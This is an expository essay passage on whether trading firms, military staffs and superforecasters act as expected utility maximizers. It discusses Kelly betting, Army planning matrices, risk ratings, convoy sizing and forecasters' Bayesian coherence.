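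Grant and Johnstone (2025) argue that investors who make a rough allowance for uncertain probabilities may hold less in stocks without being irrational. Caution that looks like loss aversion could therefore be a sensible response to uncertain estimates.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to treating Kelly's rule as right for everybody. In *The backward art of investing money*, he wrote that it suits only people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. With the 60% coin, someone whose utility is the square root of wealth maximizes expected utility by staking more than Kelly recommends (38%), and someone whose utility is −1/wealth does so by staking less (10%).

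Samuelson's *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979) opens by conceding that the Kelly bettor will end up richer than either of the other two bettors "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of bets. But an expected utility maximizer doesn't care how often one bettor beats another. The square-root bettor accepts being behind nearly always in exchange for a tiny chance of being enormously ahead.

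In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, the finance scholar Ziemba (2016) concedes that all this is correct but defends the rule as useful in practice. In one of his simulations, bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. Full Kelly betting produced median final wealth of $17,269 and ended above $100,000 in 166 of 1,000 runs. Half Kelly had a median of $8,043 and passed $100,000 only once. But full Kelly made no profit in 13% of runs, compared with under 5% for half Kelly, and full Kelly's worst run turned $1,000 into $18.

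Ziemba also quotes Markowitz's reply that Kelly's rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer if an investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved. If utility depends on final wealth instead, the rule may never come close to the best strategy, however long the game. The growth-rate assumption fits a fund that wants to advertise a high compound return, but it doesn't refute Samuelson, because it changes what the investor values.

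Outsiders mostly can't tell whether firms follow Kelly's rule. Ziemba admits that most managers won't say how they size their bets, including some known to use the rule. He reports teaching it to Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance, in 1992, but that doesn't show whether Simons used it. He also says that George Soros and Warren Buffett bet like Kelly investors, but his evidence is that they hold a few very large positions. An overconfident investor, or one less cautious than a Kelly investor, would also hold such positions.

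### Betting on a biased coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) let 61 people play the 60% coin game for real money. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals, including 14 junior employees of two leading asset managers. Each got $25 and had 30 minutes to bet on heads or tails, after being told the odds. They could keep up to $250 but learned of this limit only when they came close to it.

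About 28% of participants lost nearly everything, and only 21% reached the limit. Simulated players who always staked between 10% and 20% of their money reached it 95% of the time. Participants staked 15% on average, but they switched erratically between small and large bets. Eighteen bet everything on a single flip at least once. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those still did poorly.

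The bets on tails are better evidence that participants violated expected utility than going bust is, since someone maximizing expected utility could also go bust. For most participants $25 was a tiny part of their wealth, and someone who cared only about expected value and knew of no limit should have bet everything on heads every time. Two thirds of the participants bet on tails at least once, and nearly half did so more than five times, although the same bet on heads offered a better chance of the same prize. Some may have doubted the stated odds, but three quarters of those asked afterward believed them. The 13 people who bet on tails most often tended to do so just after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

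Other people have come closer to Kelly's rule without being taught it. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices were close to log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and close to linear utility when gambles added or subtracted fixed sums. Each pattern makes wealth grow fastest for its type of gamble, but no single utility function explains both.

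The coin game is weak evidence about experienced quantitative traders, who have programs to size their bets and years of feedback. The nearest thing to a comparison is *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), from Elm Wealth, the investment firm that Haghani founded. In the experiment, 118 young adults with financial training traded stocks and bonds on 15 past days, after seeing the next day's newspaper front page with the market prices blacked out. They guessed the direction of prices correctly 51.5% of the time, 16% of them went bust, and they didn't bet more on the days when they were more often right.

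Five veteran traders, one of them from the quantitative firm Jane Street, also played. All five made money, with a median gain of 60%. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and varied the size of their bets much more than the younger players did. But Elm Wealth chose them because they were successful, and five people are too few to show how well traders in general size their bets. The veterans' average gain of 130% also can't be compared with the younger players' 3%, because the younger players' winnings were capped at double their stake and the veterans' figures weren't capped.

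### Overruling the model

Brown's interview gives two examples of how Renaissance handled disagreement between people and its model. In one, from early 2000, the head of risk control worried about the size of the firm's positions in technology stocks. Brown replied that the computer knew what it was doing. The firm then lost heavily for three days in a row, and Brown later told Simons that the mistake had been not to appreciate the risk.

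In the second case, people did intervene. During the week of August 6, 2007, many quantitative stock funds suffered unprecedented losses at the same time. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suggested that one or more large funds had sold their positions quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash, and that this lowered the value of similar positions at other funds. In a 2011 follow-up, they found evidence in transactions data of the same kind of forced selling, made worse when the firms that normally take the other side of trades temporarily withdrew.

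Renaissance's model was predicting larger profits than Brown had ever seen. Brown wanted to keep the positions or even increase them, but Simons and the head of risk control wanted to cut them, and Brown's colleague Robert Mercer didn't object. Renaissance cut them, but more slowly because Brown resisted, and prices then rebounded sharply.

The firm may have been right to cut its positions even though prices recovered. The model's forecasts were based on a past in which nothing quite like this had happened. Further forced selling could have left the firm without the cash to hold its positions until the recovery. A small chance of that may outweigh a large expected profit, even for a firm that is only moderately risk averse. Brown concluded that the firm should keep enough in reserve to hold its positions through a crisis, which means betting less beforehand instead of selling during one.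 Cliff Asness of AQR, another firm caught in the episode, wrote in a paper quoted by Time that extreme events are more common than most models assume and that AQR had always taken them into account when sizing its bets.

### Limits on losses and risk

Firms also limit risk through standing rules, some of which are constraints that any maximizer would have to respect. A lender may demand repayment after a loss, or a regulator may forbid some positions. Clients can have a similar effect by withdrawing their money. A trade with a 60% chance of gaining 10% and a 40% chance of losing 10% earns 2% on average. If a loss would make clients leave, and the firm values their future fees at 6% of the fund, the trade costs the firm 2.4% of the fund in expected fees. The firm should decline the trade even if it counts the fund's whole gain as its own, while a client who cares only about the average return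 would want the firm to take it.

A rule that closes any position after a 10% loss is harder to justify this way. Like the disposition effect, it makes the decision to sell depend on the purchase price, though in the opposite direction. If the forecast is unchanged, a lower price is no reason to sell. But a loss can be evidence that the forecast was wrong, and the rule can also protect the firm from traders whose pay encourages excessive risk. A trader who receives 10% of any gain and pays nothing toward a loss expects to earn $50,000 from an even bet of $1 million, while the firm expects to lose $50,000.

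Risk targets can also conflict with maximizing expected utility. Suppose a fund keeps its volatility at 10% by always holding half its money in a stock with 20% volatility and the rest in cash. When the stock's expected return is 4 percentage points above the interest rate, this is the right choice for someone with γ = 1. When it is 8 points above, this is the right choice for someone with γ = 2. The fund therefore behaves as if it disliked risk twice as much when the expected return above the interest rate doubles, and no fixed γ explains both choices. The target is a constraint if clients have asked for 10% volatility, but if the managers chose it themselves, it is a departure from maximization, at least by the standard of Markowitz's first formula.

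Boyd and colleagues recommend turning most limits into penalties, so that the program can exceed a target slightly when the expected gain is large enough. This restores the trade-off that a strict limit removes. No firm seems to have published enough about its loss limits and the trades they prevented for outsiders to tell what the limits cost or whether they are consistent with one another.

### The trader, the program and the firm

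The program is the only one of the three that certainly maximizes something, but its objective may not be what the firm values. Boyd and colleagues advise managers to adjust the objective until the program performs well on past data. If it trades too much, for example, they may set its trading cost to twice their own estimate. Managers who do this choose the numbers in the objective for their results, so one cannot infer the firm's attitude to risk from its program.

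The people in the firm may not share one attitude to risk either. Brown remarked that a head of risk control always wants to cut back, because that person is paid to avoid losses, not to make money. Renaissance reduces such conflicts by paying everyone from a shared pool instead of rewarding each group for its own profits. Even so, according to Simons, Brown was so aggressive in 2007 only because Simons was determined to reduce risk. If that is right, Brown was partly reacting to Simons and might have taken a different position if deciding alone.

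A group can also have inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three partners vote on whether to cut, hold or increase a position. From best to worst, the first partner ranks the options cut, hold, increase; the second ranks them hold, increase, cut; and the third ranks them increase, cut, hold. By two votes to one, the partners prefer cutting to holding, holding to increasing, and increasing to cutting, so a series of votes could bring them back to where they started, paying trading costs each time.

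No public evidence shows whether real trading firms maximize expected utility. An outsider would need a firm's daily forecasts, limits and overrides, which firms keep secret. Returns are a poor substitute for this information. According to Ziemba, Renaissance's main fund earned 73% after fees in 2007, the year its leaders overruled the model, and 80% in 2008. Such profits are strong evidence of accurate forecasts and low trading costs, but a firm with those advantages could take risks quite inconsistently and still do very well.

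## Do military planners weigh options by expected utility?

Military staffs also compare options, but unlike trading firms, they have no common unit for measuring lives, time and ground. The US Army's planning process requires officers to develop several plans, test them against an imagined enemy and score them. This resembles an expected utility calculation, but staffs seldom assign probabilities to what the enemy might do, and the usual scoring methods don't give each outcome a fixed value.

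### From a mission to a plan

The Army's military decision-making process has seven steps. A headquarters receives a mission, analyzes it, develops possible plans ("courses of action"), wargames them, compares them, asks the commander to approve one, and issues orders. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, calls this the primary planning process for division staffs, who can use a quicker procedure to adjust a plan once fighting begins.

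The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 guide for staff officers, details the middle steps. Planners assign units to tasks and check their strength against rules of thumb. A deliberate attack should have three times the defender's strength, and a deliberate defense at least a third of the attacker's. According to the guide, a defender at that ratio has a better than 51% chance of winning, though the Army admits that such comparisons are subjective because morale and leadership are hard to gauge.

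Each plan must then be feasible with the resources available, worth the losses or risk involved, suitable for the problem (as well as legal and ethical), clearly different from the other plans, and complete. Staffs change or drop any plan that fails one of these tests.

Requiring a minimum probability of success can lead to different choices than maximizing expected utility. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, the retired Army planner Brender (2025) counts a plan as suitable if the friendly force is more likely to win than not. Suppose that success in an attack is worth 100 and failure costs 200. With a 60% chance of success, the attack passes Brender's test, but its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Another attack has a 40% chance of gaining 300 and a 60% chance of losing 50. It fails the test, although its expected value is +90. The separate test of whether a plan is worth its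 risk could rule out the first attack, but it would not reverse the rejection of the second.

In the wargame, officers play out each plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each further turn. Testing one plan against one enemy plan over three turns therefore takes two to two and a half hours. The Army suggests trying several enemy plans if time allows. In practice, staffs often analyze only the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions, according to *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article on AI in Army planning.

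Even both of those wargames together may not settle the choice, as in this example:

| | Enemy holds its ground | Enemy counterattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of plan A | 80 | 0 |
| Value of plan B | 60 | 60 |

Plan A does better against the enemy's most likely action and plan B against the most dangerous one. Plan B has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a counterattack is above 25%, so the staff has to estimate that chance. This is hard, partly because the enemy may change its plan if it guesses what the staff has chosen.

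Staffs also skip parts of the process. Harrell reports that observers at large exercises typically see division staffs develop a plan and then choose targets without wargaming the plan. Brender writes that staffs are accustomed to producing the plan their commander ordered, "with two throwaways". Comparing a plan with alternatives that nobody intends to use can't improve the choice. Brender argues for developing real alternatives, partly because the rejected ones can serve as backup plans or believable deceptions.

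Software may relieve the shortage of time. Army researchers have built an experimental program, COA-GPT, to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Staffs could then test each plan against many more enemy actions, but they would still have to decide how likely each action is and how much each result matters.

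### How a losing plan can change the winner

After the wargame, the staff usually compares the plans in a decision matrix of plans against evaluation criteria. The Army's guide gives four ways to fill it in. Officers can describe advantages and disadvantages in words, rank the plans on each criterion, mark each plan with a plus or minus, or convert the raw figures to a scale on which the worst plan gets 0 and the best gets 100. They can also give some criteria more weight.

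Suppose a staff compares three plans on two criteria:

| | Expected casualties (weight 3) | Hours to reach the objective (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 | 30 |
| Plan B | 50 | 20 |
| Plan C | 80 | 28 |

Plan C is worse than plan B on both criteria, so nobody should choose it. Yet the choice between A and B depends on whether C is in the matrix. The plan with the lowest total wins when plans are scored by rank, and the one with the highest total wins on the 0–100 scale.

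| Scoring method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, all three plans | 9 | 8 | 13 | B |
| Ranks, without plan C | 7 | 8 | – | A |
| 0–100 scale, all three plans | 300 | 425 | 40 | B |
| 0–100 scale, without plan C | 300 | 200 | – | A |

With ranks, including plan C affects the comparison between A and B because C is slightly faster than A. This moves A from second place to third on speed and adds two points to its total. With the 0–100 scale, C affects the comparison because its casualties are so high. The ten-casualty gap between A and B spans the whole scale when they are the only two plans, but only a quarter of it when C is included. Including C therefore makes an hour saved count as much as 2.7 casualties, up from 0.7.

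An expected utility maximizer can't reverse a preference in this way, because the utility of each plan depends only on its own possible outcomes. The plus-and-minus method also allows reversals if officers judge each plan against the others, but not if they judge it against a standard they set in advance, such as fewer than 45 casualties. Converting each casualty and each hour into a fixed number of points also prevents reversals. Officers may be reluctant to do this because they would have to state openly how many casualties an hour is worth.

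Reversals are a practical concern if staffs add throwaway plans. In this example, a staff that prefers plan A and adds plan C only to fill a column would recommend plan B.

The Army's guide notes that ranking plans can treat one gallon of fuel as equal to one casualty. Small changes in the weights can also change which plan wins. In an example from Army Chemical Review, where the lower total wins, two plans tie at 18 points, and the tie goes to plan A because it is better on the most important criterion. Lowering that criterion's weight by one point, to 5, gives plan A 17 points and plan B 16, so plan B wins. In 2016 the Army corrected errors in the weighting instructions of the manual then in use, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

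The guide describes the matrix as a starting point for dialogue, and the commander may choose any plan, combine several or have the staff start again. A reversal therefore changes the staff's recommendation but may not change the commander's decision. A commander who looks directly at the casualties and hours may be more consistent than the matrix.

### Rating hazards by likelihood and severity

Army officers rate a hazard by combining its likelihood with the harm it would do. In Brender's example, an enemy battalion on the objective will affect the mission "frequently" and with catastrophic results, so its risk is extremely high. Brender recommends using the two to four highest-rated risks as the criteria for choosing a plan, so a lower-rated hazard may drop out of the comparison.

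The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such ratings can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a staff calls a hazard likely if its probability is above 50%, and severe if it would destroy more than 50 vehicles. The staff rates a hazard as high risk if it is both likely and severe, medium if it is only one of these, and low if it is neither.

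| Hazard | Probability | Vehicles lost | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 60% | 10 | Medium | 6 |
| Ambush | 45% | 45 | Low | 20 |

The ambush has more than three times the expected loss but the lower rating, because it falls just short of both thresholds. A utility function could justify this ranking only if losing 45 vehicles were less than a third worse than losing ten. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random ranking when the likelier hazards tend to be milder, as is often the case. Adding categories reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because every category still groups quite different risks.

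A staff that has estimated the probability and severity of a harm as numbers can multiply them. Ratings are more useful when officers can't be more precise than "likely" or "severe", but then nobody can check whether the resulting ranking of risks is right.

### Convoys in the Second World War

Explicit calculation has sometimes worked very well in war. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States assigned scientists to study military operations, and one of their best-known results concerned the size of Atlantic convoys. The British Admiralty had long thought small convoys safer, so it considered about 40 merchant ships the best size and prohibited convoys of more than 60.

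The physicist Patrick Blackett and a team of naval analysts compared records of convoy losses. Convoys with fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5% of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1%. That is about 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the larger convoys lost no more ships even though they had many more.

The difference could have been a coincidence, so the team looked for causes. A submarine was about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. Once past the escorts, it could sink only a limited number of ships, regardless of the convoy's size. The escorts had to guard the convoy's perimeter, which grows much more slowly than the number of ships. An 80-ship convoy's perimeter was only about a seventh longer than a 40-ship convoy's.

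In a simplified planning example, 120 ships and 18 escorts must cross the ocean, each convoy has a 25% chance of being attacked, and each attack sinks four ships.

| | Three convoys of 40 | Two convoys of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts per convoy | 6 | 9 |
| Expected losses | 3 ships | 2 ships |
| Chance of losing no ships | 42% | 56% |
| Worst case | 12 ships | 8 ships |

Two larger convoys are better even before allowing for the stronger escort, because they lower both the average loss and the chance of reaching any given level of losses. Everyone who prefers fewer sinkings should therefore choose them, whatever their attitude to risk, so the analysts didn't need to know the Admiralty's utility function.

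The convoy problem was unusually well suited to calculation because the convoys had a common goal, their losses were easy to count, and there were enough crossings to give a meaningful average. A general choosing where to land an army has none of these advantages. Despite their long experience, the officers who had preferred small convoys hadn't noticed a pattern that became visible only when someone combined the records.

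### Recognizing a workable option

Commanders in action usually don't have time for a matrix or a statistical study. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein, with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, studied how experienced people make decisions under such pressure, as part of a research program for the US Army. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged about 23 years of experience, about difficult fires.

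The researchers reconstructed each fire as a timeline and picked out 156 points where the commander could have acted differently. For each point, they asked what the commander had noticed and which options had come to mind, then classified the decision. In more than 80% of cases, the commander had recognized a familiar type of situation and taken the action that usually goes with it. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases.

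Klein called this "recognition-primed" decision making. If the situation is less familiar, the commander imagines carrying out the first option that comes to mind, uses it if it would work, and otherwise changes it or moves on to the next option. Klein and other colleagues later found that naval officers handling possible air attacks also spent most of their effort understanding the situation and seldom compared options.

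Taking the first workable option may still maximize expected utility. Suppose the first option is worth 80, and further thought has a 30% chance of producing one worth 100. If delay lowers the value of either option by 10, thinking further is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 76, which is less than 80, so the commander should act at once. The commander may have learned this from years of fighting fires, without doing any arithmetic.

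But the interviews don't show that the commanders chose well. The percentages are based on how they remembered deciding, sometimes long after the fire, and people easily forget an option they rejected in a second or two. The coding also depends on what the researchers counted as a comparison. And fire commanders can learn from many similar fires, whereas a division staff may be planning the first large battle any of its members has seen.

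### Officers and intelligence agents in experiments

Experiments can test for consistency more directly. In the standard one, people choose between two programs to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. The first program saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first. Another group sees the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain, and under the second, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. Most people in this group choose the second. The outcomes are identical, so no utility function defined on the number of survivors can explain the change.

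In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave intelligence agents, college students and other adults 30 problems involving risky choices, with the wording varied. The agents changed their choices with the wording more than the students did, and were also more confident in them. The other adults were generally about as inconsistent as the students, so age alone is a poor explanation for the agents' greater inconsistency.

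Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, argues that such inconsistencies grow because experienced people rely on the "gist" of a problem. They judge that saving some people is better than possibly saving none, and that nobody dying is better than some people dying for certain. Reyna thinks this is often a good way to decide and that people who do so tend to avoid dangerous risks in daily life. Reyna may be right that the method is useful, but still concedes that the choices are inconsistent.

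The psychologist David Mandel raised a serious objection to the disease problem: "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, which leaves open what happens to the other 400. When he wrote "exactly 200" in a 2014 study, the usual effect disappeared, although Reyna's group has disputed this explanation. If experienced agents read more into what a statement leaves unsaid, some of their apparent inconsistency may come from sensibly interpreting an incomplete report.

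Other studies have looked at whether officers have the same attitude to risk across different kinds of decisions. Hayden and Thomas (1982), in *Risk, Decision Frames, and Experience*, surveyed about 300 US Army officers about combat, financial and career decisions. The officers were bolder in combat decisions than in financial ones, and senior officers tended to be relatively bolder than junior ones. This pattern is consistent with expected utility maximization, because a utility function can curve differently for ground gained in battle than for dollars in a budget, and an officer may reasonably think caution is more dangerous in combat.

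Hayden and Thomas suggest that the Army may promote officers who take risks. They observe that superiors tend to judge officers' decisions only by their outcomes. If so, a bold officer who has been lucky will look better than a careful one with average results, and the senior ranks will fill with bold officers even if boldness does no good on average. The survey results don't distinguish this from other explanations, such as officers becoming bolder with experience.

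Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, asked military officers and defense civilians whether to attack a target when civilians were likely to die. They were more willing when the target was more valuable and less willing when the expected casualties were higher, a trade-off of the kind expected utility requires. But their answers also depended on whether Roblyer told them their side was winning or losing. When both the target's value and expected casualties were high, those told they were losing were more likely to support the attack. Roblyer found a similar pattern in six years of Israeli attacks during the second Intifada.

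Roblyer explains the effect with prospect theory, in which people take more risks when they are behind. Expected utility can also explain it, because a side about to lose a war may gain more from destroying the same target than a side already winning comfortably. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to tell participants how much the attack would change the chance of winning the war, and keep that change the same whether their side is winning or losing.

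### Orders and laws as utilities

Military missions also create goals that can make it sensible to take risks. Suppose a commander has orders to reach a river 10 kilometers away by dawn. One plan will certainly advance 8 kilometers. Another has a 40% chance of advancing 12 and a 60% chance of advancing only 2, for an average of 6. If only reaching the river matters, success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, so the second plan is better, with an expected utility of 0.4 compared with 0 for the first.

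*Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues, 1996) reports a series of studies for the US Army that extended prospect theory to military decisions by treating the goal as a reference point. The first study strongly supported the extended theory. But expected utility theory also predicts that officers will gamble when they are short of the goal, if their orders make success all that counts. Their gambling violates expected utility if they still do it when falling slightly short would be nearly as good, or if rewording the goal changes their choices.

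The choices in their last study are harder to defend as maximization. Some participants received decision aids for analyzing intelligence and for wargaming. The aids helped individuals assess the situation more accurately, but groups with the aids tended to recommend risky plans that were unlikely to succeed. A poorer understanding of the situation didn't explain this tendency. More explicit analysis therefore doesn't always bring a staff closer to the best choice.

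Orders seldom contain a complete utility function. They state the mission and its purpose, but not how many casualties the mission is worth. The Army's process partly fills this gap by having commanders state how much risk they will accept. Commanders must also get approval from above for risks that could endanger the higher commander's mission. A battalion commander's decision may still fit the battalion's orders but be wrong for the division if the orders omit something the division values.

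Legal limits are harder to express as utilities. If breaking the law had a large but finite disutility, a big enough military advantage would outweigh it, and the law would no longer be a prohibition. If the disutility were infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation would rule out a plan. Nearly every plan carries some such chance, so nearly all plans would be equally bad. An infinite disutility also violates the continuity axiom.

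A simpler approach is to treat prohibitions as limits on which options a planner may consider. The Army does this when it screens out illegal plans before scoring the rest. The planner can then maximize expected utility among the remaining plans. This works for deliberate acts, such as aiming at civilians, which a planner can rule out.

Unintended harm to civilians falls under a different rule, the principle of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Roblyer describes a 2007 attack on a compound in Afghanistan in which seven children died. According to officials, US forces had known that children were there but thought the target, a senior al-Qaida commander, was important enough to justify the risk. The law requires officers to make such comparisons but does not specify how much advantage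 justifies how much harm. Two officers with different utility functions could therefore both believe they were obeying it, as could one officer who weighed the same harm differently from week to week.

### Confidence and rare wars

Planners also need accurate probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the judgment of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, most of them at colleges for senior officers. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

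| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely to be true | 57% |
| 10% likely to be true | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each person by the average squared difference between their probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better. The average score was 0.280, and about 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of this knowledge.

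Errors of this size can make a bad plan look good. Suppose an operation gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 300 if it fails. Its expected utility is +60 at a 90% chance of success and −72 at 57%.

The officials' beliefs were also inconsistent. For example, Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. If their beliefs obeyed the rules of probability, the two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 pairs. Officials seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, so a staff has good reason to consider several explanations of what the enemy is doing.

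These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they work carefully and in groups. Friedman notes that Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the forecasts underconfident. But officials often have to act quickly, and first impressions can influence later analysis. The bias can also be partly corrected. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 scored by those who hadn't. Each official took only one survey, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

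War provides much less feedback than Friedman's survey. A commander whose plans succeed half the time has a 17% chance of winning at least seven battles out of ten, and few commanders fight ten comparable battles in a career. Commanders rarely state a probability of success beforehand, and when they do, the record is often secret. A defeat after a 70% forecast of victory could be due to bad judgment or bad luck, and no one can replay the battle to find out which, or see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

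## Are superforecasters coherent as well as accurate?

Forecasting tournaments supply much of the feedback that military planners lack. Participants state numerical probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, and the organizers score every forecast. The best-known participants are the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead. Their accuracy is well established, but that doesn't settle whether their beliefs also obey the rules of probability or whether they make consistent choices.

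### Choosing and scoring the forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored four yearly forecasting tournaments among five university teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts for one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, on more than 500 questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The project won every year by a wide margin. At the end of each year it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into teams. Forecasters just below that cut-off may be practically as good.

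Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the selection. A season lasted about nine months and usually had more than 100 questions. The project ranked people who traded in its prediction markets by their earnings, and everyone else by their Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60% chance of staying in power until the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of being ousted. The score is

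- (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32 if Assad stays
- (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72 if Assad is ousted

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and answering 50% always scores 0.5. (Friedman's study of military officials counted only one of the two squares, so its scores are half as large.)

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.42 by reporting 70%, 0.50 by reporting 50% and 0.60 by reporting 100%.

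The top 2% of forecasters did not fall back toward the average the next year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. Part of the reason may be that the elite teams gave them better colleagues. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters also beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. But Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, acknowledges that the tournaments did not show that superforecasters could reliably beat large financial markets.

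### What a tournament leaves out

Expected utility theory requires both probabilities and utilities, but a forecasting tournament tests only the probabilities. The project paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy, so superforecasters competed for status. People with accurate beliefs can also bet badly, as some players in Haghani and Dewey's coin game did when they bet on tails despite knowing that the coin favored heads.

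A forecaster's stated probability can be a strategic choice as well as a report of belief. During Tetlock's seminar, the political scientist Robert Axelrod remarked that an analyst who says 100% and turns out to be right becomes the person everyone consults, while one who says 95% doesn't. Kahneman agreed that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%. Under the Brier rule, saying 100% worsens the expected score by only 0.005. An analyst who cares about promotion could therefore maximize expected utility by giving slightly worse forecasts.

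The tournament was also a poor test of whether beliefs were consistent. The website forced the probabilities for each question to add up to 100%, and the tournament didn't collect conditional forecasts in a way that would reveal contradictions. The forecasters' revisions are a better test. By Bayes' rule, a person shouldn't expect their own probability to drift in a predictable direction. So if it starts at p, the squared changes up to and including the final outcome should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast of 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and then to 0% when the event fails to happen has a total of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.22.

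One such total proves nothing, because surprising news sometimes arrives. But Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (who also made the argument about small bets) applied this test to the project's data and found that most forecasters' probabilities consistently moved too much. This result covers forecasters in general, so superforecasters may have done better. The test also doesn't separate consistency from accuracy. Someone who updates perfectly from a badly mistaken starting point can fail it too, because events will surprise them more often than they expect.

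### Five problems with exact answers

The most direct evidence on superforecasters' coherence comes from two online surveys in *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017). The surveys compared superforecasters with less accurate "regular" forecasters from the same tournaments and with University of Pennsylvania undergraduates who had never taken part. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

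The second survey included five problems that require Bayes' rule. In one, 1% of women who attend routine screening at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have cancer and 9.6% of those who don't. Respondents had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

Among 1,000 such women, ten would have cancer, and eight of those would test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 would also test positive. So about 103 women would test positive, and eight of them, or 7.8%, would have cancer. Someone who accepts the figures in the problem but answers 80% holds contradictory beliefs. The usual cause is base-rate neglect, which here means ignoring how rare the disease is.

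Mellers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within one percentage point.

| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which urn a black ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part after a positive scan | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
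| Which jar a plain cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV infection after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did clearly better on every problem, but most of them still got the wrong answer on three of the five. They did best on the HIV problem, which gives the numbers of true and false positives directly (10 and 40), so the only step left is to divide 10 by 50. The urn problem has smaller numbers but requires combining the roll of a die with the contents of two urns. Much of the difficulty seems to be in setting up the calculation.

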